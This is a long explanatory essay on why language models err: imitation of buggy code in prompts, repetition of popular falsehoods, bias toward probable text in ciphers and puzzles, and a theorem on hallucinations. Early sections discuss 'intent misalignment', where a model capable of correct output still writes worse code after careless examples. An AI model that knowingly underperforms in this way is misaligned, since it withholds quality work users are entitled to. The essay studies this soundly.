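A model is *intent misaligned* if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and it passes both parts of a further test:

1. It is capable of outputting A.
2. It is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and Chen and colleagues say that the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

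For Codex, data support the first part of the test, since the same models wrote fewer bugs after correct examples. For the second part, the researchers told the model to write correct code and assumed, without running the fine-tuning, that it could easily be fine-tuned to detect such an instruction. The assumption is plausible, because recognising a plainly worded comment is much easier than writing the programs.

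The definition is also broad. The ideal predictor in the Canberra example can give the right answer, because it does so when the prompt is laid out like an answer key. If it can also tell that the user wants the truth, it counts as misaligned whenever it says Sydney, even if it didn't choose to mislead anyone. The test is therefore useful for identifying failures that a better prompt or light training could fix, but not for establishing a motive.

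### Imitation or confusion

Codex may have written worse code after the buggy examples simply because they were unlike its training data. Models often do worse on such input. If so, Codex was not capable of writing good code after such a prompt, and the failure was one of robustness. Chen and colleagues considered this the most important objection to their conclusion, but they thought it unlikely to be a large factor because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had designed the bugs to be ordinary ones, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos.

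The reply addresses unfamiliar bugs but only partly addresses unfamiliar prompts. Three textbook exercises in a row, each with a clear description and a wrong solution, may be much rarer on GitHub than any of the bugs in them. Examples that were correct but equally odd would have made a good control. Checking whether the new bugs resembled the ones in the prompt would also have helped, since an unfamiliar prompt would presumably cause errors of all sorts.

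Chess lets us separate the two explanations because the model's estimate of a player's skill can be changed directly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small transformers to predict the next character in the move records of millions of games people played online. The records didn't include the players' ratings, but a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could still tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 about 90% of the time. The model had learned to estimate skill because doing so helps it predict moves, including bad ones.

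Karvonen then took the average difference between the model's internal activity on strong players' games and on weak players' games, and added it to the model's activity during play. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from about 17% to 43%. In games from the normal starting position, the model already won about 70% of the time, and the gain was small. Subtracting the difference made the model play much worse.

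A game that opens with 20 random moves is unlike the training data, and it also looks like it was played by two terrible players. Telling the model that the players were strong more than doubled its win rate. That shouldn't have helped much if unfamiliarity were the only problem, so a good part of the weak play came from the model's estimate of the players' skill. The remaining gap to 70% could reflect real confusion, or random moves may leave positions that are harder to win. The result shows that next-token training can produce this mechanism, but it comes from a small model trained only on chess and doesn't prove that Codex fails for the same reason. Chen and colleagues had suggested a related remedy for code, labeling the pretraining data by quality and then putting the "high quality" label in the prompt.

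### Mistakes that many people share

The Codex prompts contained evidence of a careless author, but a model can also repeat a common mistake after a neutral prompt, as with the answer "Sydney". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested this with *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions on topics such as health, law and finance that some people answer wrongly because of a common false belief. One question is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, which many people wrongly believe causes arthritis.

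The best model tested on TruthfulQA, a version of GPT-3 with a helpful prompt, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with similar wording, so the form of the questions didn't explain the drop in truthfulness.

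Two features of the test exaggerate the trend. The researchers chose some questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which lowers that model's score. An answer that says nothing false also counts as truthful, which helps small models that give vague or irrelevant replies. Neither feature fully explains the decline in the GPT-J family, because its larger models were also more informative, and their falsehoods were often popular ones. Models also state falsehoods that appear in no training text, but those have a different cause.

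*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find more cases of this kind. Inverse scaling means that performance on a task gets worse as a model's loss on its original training objective improves. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes and none met the criteria for a first or second prize. The organisers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind spanning five orders of magnitude in training compute. They also had people check the answer keys, because any quiz with its true and false labels swapped would show inverse scaling.

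"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" attributes larger models' worse performance to unwanted imitation of the training data on only one of the 11 prize-winning tasks, Modus Tollens. The task is named after a rule: if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false. People often get such inferences wrong, and larger models may have learned to make the same mistake. But the people who checked a sample of the answers agreed with 98.8% of them, which suggests that careful people don't usually make this error, and the proposed cause remains a hypothesis.

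Two other winners are closer to the Codex experiment, although every worked example in their prompts is correct. In Hindsight Neglect, the model has to say whether a bet was worth taking. In all the examples, the good bets happen to win and the bad ones lose. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins, so a model that has learned to judge bets by their results gets it wrong. Larger models did worse on other winning tasks for nearly the opposite reason, because they stuck to familiar text when the prompt asked for something else.

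Many of these results did not hold up as evidence about scale. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which has 540 billion parameters. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling, and on six the decline reversed at the largest sizes. GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect, although McKenzie and colleagues show it "correcting" a spelling error that the prompt had asked it to copy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA and that post-training produced the large improvement. This is consistent with the base model already having much of the knowledge but repeating popular beliefs.

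### Flawed code in the prompt today

Recent studies of bad code in the prompt mostly concern security flaws and don't repeat the Codex design, but one includes the control that Codex lacked. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 145 tasks from publicly recorded security flaws in 51 open-source projects. For each task, they remove a stretch of code and ask a model to write the missing part, without mentioning security. They then run functional tests on the result and attack it with a known exploit.

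In 74 of the tasks, the project also contained similar code with the same weakness. Across three models, adding one such example to the prompt raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points, even though the prompt also showed the correct safeguard. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same position raised it by only 0.6 points, so the effect came mostly from what the example contained rather than from extra or distracting text.

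Good examples also affect the code a model writes. One task was to write part of a program that reads GIF images, where a width of zero causes a crash. Given any of four selections of code from the project that lacked a check for zero, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote code that passed the tests but was vulnerable to this crash in every run. When the selection included another image reader that had the check, GPT-5.4 reproduced the check and its code was secure in every run. A check for zero is easy to write, so the model could surely have added one without the example.

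But imitation explains only a small part of the insecure code. The six models in the main comparison wrote working but exploitable code 44.3% of the time when the prompt contained only the file to be completed. A general instruction to write secure code raised the share of secure answers by 1.3 points, and the comment in the Codex prompts also helped only a little. Coding agents, which search the project themselves, wrote exploitable code in 61.6% of the runs where they had come across an insecure example and 48.4% of the other runs, but the tasks that led them to such examples may also have been harder.

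*SoK* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that models do not learn vulnerabilities from exposure in the prompt. It gave six models either vulnerable code or the patched version and looked for vulnerabilities in what they wrote. The vulnerable version raised the rate of vulnerabilities by 1.0% to 5.5%, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Explicitly asking the models to mimic the pattern made no consistent difference.

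This looks too confident. The average model produced about 48 vulnerabilities only when given vulnerable code and about 31 only when given patched code, which *SoK* describes as symmetrical. *SoK* also tests for significance with Fisher's exact test, which treats the two groups as unrelated, although they seem to be based on two versions of the same code. Comparing the versions pair by pair would be more likely to detect a small difference. Together, the two studies suggest that one bad example has a modest effect on current models, and that most of their insecure code has other causes.

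Both studies put security flaws in the prompt, but code can be poor in many other ways. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on matched pairs of cleaner and messier projects, but didn't check whether the model wrote cleaner code in the cleaner projects.

### Old bugs without a bad example

Models also reproduce specific human bugs when the prompt contains none. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code that came before each of 546 known bugs in Java projects and had them continue it. On average, a model's next line was closer to the corrected version 151 times and to the buggy version 149 times. Of the buggy completions, 44% matched the original bug exactly (83% for GPT-4o). *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists an earlier study in which GitHub Copilot repeated a known vulnerability about 33% of the time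 and produced the fix 25% of the time.

Such lines are a difficult sample, since a programmer has already got each of them wrong. The models may also have memorised the buggy version. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of memorisation by checking whether the buggy and fixed versions of 16,899 Java lines appeared in a public training set. Neither version appeared for 67% of the pairs, only the fix appeared for 14%, and only the bug appeared for 7%. The small open models they tested produced the bug more often than the fix in every group, and most of all when only the bug had been in the training data. Having only the fix in the training data helped very little.

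Memory therefore makes the problem worse but doesn't account for all of it. A bug that got past its author and perhaps a reviewer is likely to look natural, and predictors tend to produce natural-looking code. The measure also favours bugs somewhat, because a completion had to match either the buggy or the fixed version exactly, and the fixes tended to be longer and so harder to match.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the buggy and fixed versions. When they scored each version by its least probable token, the fix won in 68% to 79% of pairs, regardless of which versions the model had seen in training. They take this as a sign that the models "know" the fix should be more probable. But the preference for the fix was stronger when only the bug had been in the training data than when only the fix had, which is strange if the score measures knowledge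 of correct code. The fix won less often when they scored the versions by perplexity. StarCoder2-7B then preferred the fix in 62% of pairs when it had seen only the fix, and in 44% when it had seen only the bug.

### A model's own mistakes

A model that writes a long answer also reads its own earlier output, so its mistakes can serve as bad examples. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by planting different numbers of errors in a model's history and measuring its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the number of errors rose. Larger models were no less affected, even though they coped better with long inputs. Each mistake therefore makes the next one more likely, whereas the older argument about compounding errors assumes that every token has the same chance of being wrong.

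The effect also appears outside calculation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt problems 50 times each, with and without wrong answers earlier in the conversation. On a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4.1's success rates on problems without the errors barely correlated with its success rates after two errors (0.13). The correlation was much stronger for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73). So earlier wrong answers can lead a model to fail problems it normally gets right, though models differ a good deal.

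Reasoning before the answer may help more than size does. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on looking up numbers and keeping a running total. Errors in the history caused further errors at every model size from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but the effect disappeared when the models ran in thinking mode, which has them write out their reasoning first. A model that works out the next step from scratch depends less on whether the earlier steps looked competent. This result is for short sums and may not carry over to code, where the model often has to build on earlier work.

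## Why are improbable correct answers harder to produce?

A model that repeats a common human mistake may be predicting text accurately. But models also make mistakes that a perfect predictor would avoid. For example, a model that can decode a secret message into an ordinary sentence may fail when the decoded sentence is unusual, even though the decoding rule is the same.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted this pattern from the pretraining objective. They argued that training on next-word prediction should leave a model sensitive to three probabilities, even on deterministic tasks, where a fixed rule settles the answer:

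- the probability of the correct answer as a piece of text;
- the probability of the task, meaning how often ordinary text illustrates it;
- the probability of the input, which they expected to matter less often.

Their claim is that some answers and tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't manage them.

### A cipher as a guess

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "come" becomes "pbzr" and "code" becomes "pbqr". Decoding means moving each letter back, regardless of what the message means.

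A statistical model can still treat decoding as a guess about which message lies behind the letters. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{message} \mid \text{letters}) \propto P(\text{letters} \mid \text{message}) \times P(\text{message}).$$

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well the letters fit a candidate message. The second, the prior, is the message's probability as text before seeing the letters. For a perfect decoder, the likelihood is zero for every message except the right one, so the prior makes no difference. A trained network can only estimate the likelihood, so several messages remain possible and the prior helps determine which one it chooses.

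One of the test sentences was "Well, if they don't code, so be it", in which "code" replaces the more natural "come". To use invented numbers, suppose a model links each cipher letter to the right plain letter with probability 0.97 and spreads the other 0.03 evenly over the 25 wrong letters. The two words differ in one letter, so the cipher text favours "code" by 0.97 to 0.0012, or about 808 to 1. If "come" is 10,000 times more probable than "code" in that sentence, the combined odds are about 12 to 1 in favour of "come", and a model using greedy decoding would write "come" every time. If the probability of linking each letter correctly rose to 0.999, the cipher text would favour "code" by about 25,000 to 1, and the combined odds would be 2.5 to 1 in favour of "code".

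Rare tasks should make this worse, because a model with little practice estimates the likelihood less accurately. In the extreme case, the model can get no information from the letters and can only produce text that is probable regardless of the input. Some of GPT-4's errors look like this. Given a message about a doctor who founded a university, encoded with a shift of 10, it wrote the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

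McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe the problem that a model has to solve. They leave open how the model solves it, and don't claim that it computes these two factors separately.

The cipher error differs from the "Sydney" error, which comes from misleading training text. If people's decoded messages are correct, a perfect predictor gives "code" all the probability. Better prediction would therefore fix the cipher error, so it counts as a lack of ability under the test that came out of the argument over GPT-3.

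### The experiments on GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site to vary the probability of the answer. They used another language model to replace some words with improbable but grammatical ones, turning "building a bridge" into "climbing a jungle". They then shuffled the words of these altered sentences to make a third, very improbable set. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when the correct answers were original sentences and when they were shuffled ones.

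| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

In another test, the researchers changed one word in each sentence to a similar but unlikely one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both wrote the likely word more often than the correct one, for example writing that names "were changed" instead of "were chanted". But not every error replaced a word with a likelier one. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as the rarer word "decryption", probably because the instructions were about ciphers.

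For the probability of the task, they compared common tasks with rare variants that seem no harder:

| Common variant | Accuracy | Rare variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher with a shift of 3 | 76% | Cipher with a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | Compute (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
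| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

GPT-4 scored at least 50% on ciphers that shift letters by 1, 3 or 13 places, the most common shifts in web text, and below 3% on every other shift. Anyone who can shift letters by one place and by three can presumably also shift them by two.

The probability of the input mattered less, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences into rot-13, its accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones, but most tasks showed little or no effect. The exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, where the effect was large. A model can't work out a birthday from a name, so the birthday must have appeared in its training data.

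The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), adds tests of Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The same trends appeared in most comparisons where a model scored well above zero, although Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well. Asking GPT-4 to write out its steps raised its cipher scores considerably but didn't remove either trend. The paper notes that next-word prediction may not be the only cause, because any system that models text is likely to favour probable text.

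### Tokens, difficulty and practice

Language models process tokens rather than letters, which might make letter puzzles unfairly hard for them. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and both got more than 99% right. Their replacement words also had as many letters and tokens as the originals. Cipher text breaks into much stranger tokens than English words do, so tokenization may still lower cipher scores overall. But it can't easily explain why models are worse at reversing a list when the answer is improbable, since that task requires no spelling.

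It is harder to rule out that the improbable versions are simply more difficult. Shuffled sentences are harder for people to hold in mind too, and the researchers didn't test people on these tasks. Accuracy also fell on grammatical but odd sentences, which are a fairer comparison. Among the rare variants, picking out second letters may be harder for a model that doesn't take individual letters as input. Sorting provides a better control, because web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82% and 80%), so reversing the order doesn't always make sorting harder.

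Limited practice on rare tasks is the proposed cause of the task effect more than a rival explanation for it, and a later experiment tested this directly. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) mixed examples of chosen tasks into the pretraining text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, controlling how often each task appeared. The larger models learned the rare tasks and the smaller ones did not. Rarity therefore does make tasks harder to learn, but increasing model size can compensate for it.

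How common a skill is can be a poor guide to how much a model has trained on it. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) found that several small models did no better in widely used programming languages than in less common ones. One scored 2.35 in PHP and 2.05 in Java, though the comparison shows little when scores are this low. Rare words don't always hurt performance either. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a test of whether models prefer grammatical sentences, preferences that depend on visible cues such as agreement endings stayed stable or improved when the sentences used rare words.

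### A model trained to reason

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to work through problems in a hidden chain of thought. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a preview version, which decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is larger, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

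The length of o1's hidden reasoning was a second measure of difficulty. On all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was improbable. Token counts can also differ when accuracy barely does. For instance, o1 formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare task variants. The researchers then made the tests harder, in case near-perfect scores were hiding a difference. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded messages shifted by 12 and 13 letters about equally well when the message was probable, but when the message was improbable, it did worse with 12, the rarer shift.

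McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The hidden reasoning in o1 is itself generated text, so it may drift towards probable wording. Or the model may in effect choose between lines of reasoning and favour those that end in a plausible answer. OpenAI had not published enough about o1 to tell which was right.

### Familiar problems with changed answers

Research on newer models has mostly moved to other tasks. An exception is *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025), which tested GPT-4o on shift ciphers in December 2024. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o decoded every English text but only 28% of texts made of nonsense words. When asked for a table of letter substitutions along with the answer, it produced correct tables but didn't apply them reliably, and with a shift of 6 it decoded only 10% of the English texts correctly. Nonsense words also tend to break into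 more tokens, so the gap between English and nonsense may not come from probability alone.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, separated familiarity from difficulty by editing 97 famous puzzles to make them trivial. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

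The models, including reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, did well on the originals but worse on the trivial versions, where they often reused steps from the famous solution. The researchers then retold 64 of the trivial puzzles in a new setting, such as football fans who switch teams, and every model improved. The retold puzzles needed the same logic, so difficulty can't account for the improvement. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar pattern in eleven models, which were nearly perfect on 25 well-known puzzles but did worse than people on altered versions.

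These results extend the original hypothesis from answers that are improbable in general to answers that are improbable after a particular wording. "Yes" is a common word, but a famous puzzle makes its usual answer very likely, and one changed number is only weak evidence against that answer.

### Probability problems in 2026

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, June 2026) examines this question in eight more recent models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each tested with and without chain-of-thought reasoning. The average score was 0.96 on 50 standard exercises from a university textbook and 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive problems. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning had the best score on the counterintuitive problems, 0.84.

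That difference alone is weak evidence about the effect of answer probability. The researchers chose the 20 problems because intuition misleads people on them, and reworded the well-known ones so that models wouldn't recognise them. Misleading intuitions, unfamiliar wording and plain difficulty could all have lowered the score.

With one exception, the models were almost perfect on classic paradoxes in their usual wording, though these are also counterintuitive. When Avena and colleagues disguised the same problems in new stories, performance fell by more than 20% on average. Some of the stronger models recognised the originals anyway, so the drop may understate how much the models relied on familiarity. On the other hand, the disguised problems may be harder to read.

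One problem reverses the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant does better by switching. In the new version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, and the contestant wants one particular sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary one. The host was certain to do this if the contestant's door hides the wanted sheep, but had only a 50% chance of doing it if that door hides the car. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the wanted sheep as the car, so the contestant should stay, but several models still said to switch.

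In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues checked whether models knew the relevant facts. Each question described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Four models, given only the two names to choose from, answered 2.5% to 37% of questions incorrectly, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. In six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors were on questions where the model had correctly answered two separate questions about the deciding facts. The errors almost disappeared when the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt.

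The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, so they weren't simply choosing the more famous name. This could still fit the Bayesian account, because fame may both make a name more probable and give the model more training on facts about that person. Hu and colleagues suspect that links between a person and a particular award or institution mislead the models, but without access to the training data, they couldn't measure how common those links are.

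These studies of newer models are good evidence that familiar patterns still mislead models in 2026. But unlike the original experiments, none of them measures the probability of each correct answer while holding the task fixed, so they don't show how large the original effect would be today.

There is also evidence that instructions can overcome models' tendency to produce familiar text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models without giving any examples of the output. The correct responses looked very unlike ordinary text, but each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Performance varied a lot, however, and the researchers found that plausible wording strongly constrained what the models wrote.

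### Rare programming languages

Programming offers a more practical test of rare tasks. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 short problems to be solved in five obscure languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. Python has 340 to 60,000 times as many GitHub projects as each of these languages. The best models solved every problem in Python or JavaScript, but no more than about 11% in any of the obscure languages.

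Rarity is only part of the reason, because the inventors of these languages deliberately made them hard to use. In a follow-up with coding agents, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), all six agents did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, even though Whitespace has far fewer projects on GitHub.

The agents could run their code and fix it. Among the strongest, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. In Brainfuck they often turned a rare task into a common one by writing a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 of the 80 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's from 64 to 27. McCoy and colleagues had similarly expected code to help with their own tasks, because a program that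 shifts letters does so correctly whether or not the result is a likely sentence.

### When the prior helps

The same bias makes a model more accurate when the correct answer is an ordinary one. If the cipher text in the invented example had decoded to "come", the letters and the prior would both favor that word, and the odds against "code" would be about 8 million to 1. Even if the model misread a letter, it could use the rest of the sentence to correct the error. Such corrections presumably account for part of GPT-4's 51% accuracy on probable messages.

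Favoring probable text is useful when the input contains errors. Someone who asks for a clean copy of a badly typed note wants the likely words rather than the exact letters. This tendency causes mistakes only when the exact letters matter, as in a cipher.

The prior can also raise a model's score when the model lacks the skill being tested. GPT-4 counted the items in a list more accurately when the total was a common number such as 30 than when it was a nearby but less common number such as 29. A model that loses count and writes a round number will sometimes be right by luck. High accuracy on ordinary sentences and round numbers may therefore overstate how well a model can decode or count.

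## Why do models state falsehoods even when the training text is true?

Nothing in a person's name suggests their birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

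Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. Some hallucinations, such as "Sydney", repeat false statements from the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if every statement in that text were true. They also argue that the usual way of grading models rewards those errors.

### Telling true statements from false ones

Let $X$ be a set of plausible texts, such as well-formed statements about birthdays. It consists of the valid texts $V$ and the errors $E$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that gives errors zero probability. The model's distribution is $\hat p$, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that $\hat p$ gives to $E$.

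Kalai and colleagues compare writing such texts with a simpler task, "Is it valid?". Half of the test items come from $p$, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The task is to say which is which. A language model's probabilities can serve as the classifier with no further training: an item counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. For any model,

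$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The rule can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. An accepted error adds more than $1/|E|$ to the model's error rate but only $1/(2|E|)$ to the rule's error rate, because the errors together make up half of the test, in equal shares. That explains the factor of 2 for accepted errors.

Suppose the model gives low probabilities to valid texts that make up a fifth of the training distribution, so the rule wrongly rejects them. These texts are a tenth of the test. If the model gives all rejected texts, both valid texts and errors, the same total probability as the training distribution does, that total is also a fifth. Very little of it can go to valid texts, because there are at most $|V|$ of them, each with probability at most $1/|E|$, so the rest goes to errors.

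The two subtracted terms account for the slack in that last step. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is the maximum total probability of the low-rated valid texts, and it is small when each question has many wrong answers. The term $\delta$ is the difference between the total probabilities that $\hat p$ and $p$ assign to the texts rated above $1/|E|$.

An invented example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose there are 1,000 people, the text states each person's birthday equally often in the long run, and the model has seen 800 of the birthdays. It gives each of those 800 a probability of 1/1,000 and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 people. Each of these statements gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The rule therefore rejects the 200 unseen birthdays and classifies everything else correctly, for an error rate of 10%. With $\delta$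 at zero, the model must be wrong at least 19.7% of the time. It is wrong 19.9% of the time, since one in 365 of its guesses about the other 200 people is correct.

### Why pretraining encourages the guess

The model in the example could avoid all errors by never mentioning the other 200 people. It would then put all its probability on the seen birthdays, while the text puts only 80% there, so $\delta$ would be 0.2 and the bound would allow an error rate of zero. But the model would give zero probability to the first new birthday in fresh text, so its loss would be infinite. A model that only repeated its training text word for word would also avoid errors and fail in the same way, because pretraining also aims to predict new text.

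Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and how often things happen. If a forecaster gives an average chance of rain of 30%, it should rain on about 30% of days. The term $\delta$ measures a weak form of this, at a single threshold. Call the texts above the threshold $T$, multiply the model's probability for each of them by a factor $s$, and rescale everything to sum to one. At $s = 1$ the slope of the expected cross-entropy is

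$$\hat p(T) - p(T),$$

whose size is $\delta$. Unless the slope is zero, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss. A network flexible enough to make such a simple change should therefore end up with a small $\delta$.

A small $\delta$ is weak evidence that a model is accurate. A model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero, and in the example it would be wrong 99.7% of the time. A chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, provides some direct evidence that pretraining produces calibration in a stronger sense. The base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely match how often it is right, though they match less well after reinforcement learning.

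### Facts that appear once

Nobody can count the facts missing from real text, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often a new one will turn up. If a random statement is removed from the training text, it is new to the remaining text exactly when it appeared only once. The share of statements that appear once therefore estimates the chance that the next statement will be new.

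If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model can only guess these, and a calibrated model will state a birthday about as often as the text does. Nearly all the guesses will be wrong, so its error rate will be at least about 20%. The model may still perfectly remember the birthdays that appeared once, because they only indicate how many others are missing and need not be among the errors.

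The theorem covers questions as well as bare statements, and it allows the training text to contain "I don't know". Write sr for the share of the $N$ training examples that answer a question answered nowhere else in the data, and $|E_c|$ for the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for birthdays. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

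With sr at 20% and $\delta$ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated learner can reach an error rate of about 20% with enough examples, so no proof could raise this minimum much.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. Suppose the text mentions 20 people's birthdays once each and 80 people's ten times each. A fifth of the people appear once, but they account for only 20 of the 820 statements, so the floor on the error rate is about 2.4%. The theorem also assumes that questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text, so users who mostly ask about obscure people would see more errors.

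The prediction fits country capitals, which appear many times in web text and which models rarely get wrong. It fits references to books and articles less well, because most publications are mentioned repeatedly, yet models are notorious for inventing references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the network is a poor way to store such facts. That may be right, but it means the once-seen share can't predict the total error rate, since a high rate of errors on common facts never counts against the theory. Kalai and colleagues also report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between errors, once-seen facts and calibration.

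The general bound also covers poor models. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it, so it makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". If both sentences are equally common, the model must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. Similarly, across ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" each time, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

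### Errors are not inevitable

A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise abstains also makes none. These systems don't contradict the theorem, because they don't match the frequencies of text. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for a wider audience, likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable for language models that can abstain.

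In the theorem, "calibrated" describes how often a model writes a text compared with how often people write it. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure is badly calibrated in this sense if people abstain less often. It can still be well calibrated in the everyday sense, by giving accurate probabilities when asked how sure it is.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that every computable model must hallucinate, whatever its training. They pair each model in a class with a different input and define the "true" answer to that input as something other than the model's output. Every model in the class is therefore wrong on at least one input. Because these answers are chosen to make the models wrong, the proof doesn't show how often a model errs on questions about birthdays. It also counts any output other than the true answer as a hallucination,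 including "I don't know". Their better example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can answer correctly in all cases. But their proof requires the model to answer yes or no every time. A model that may abstain can avoid falsehoods by leaving questions unanswered, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

### When guessing never loses

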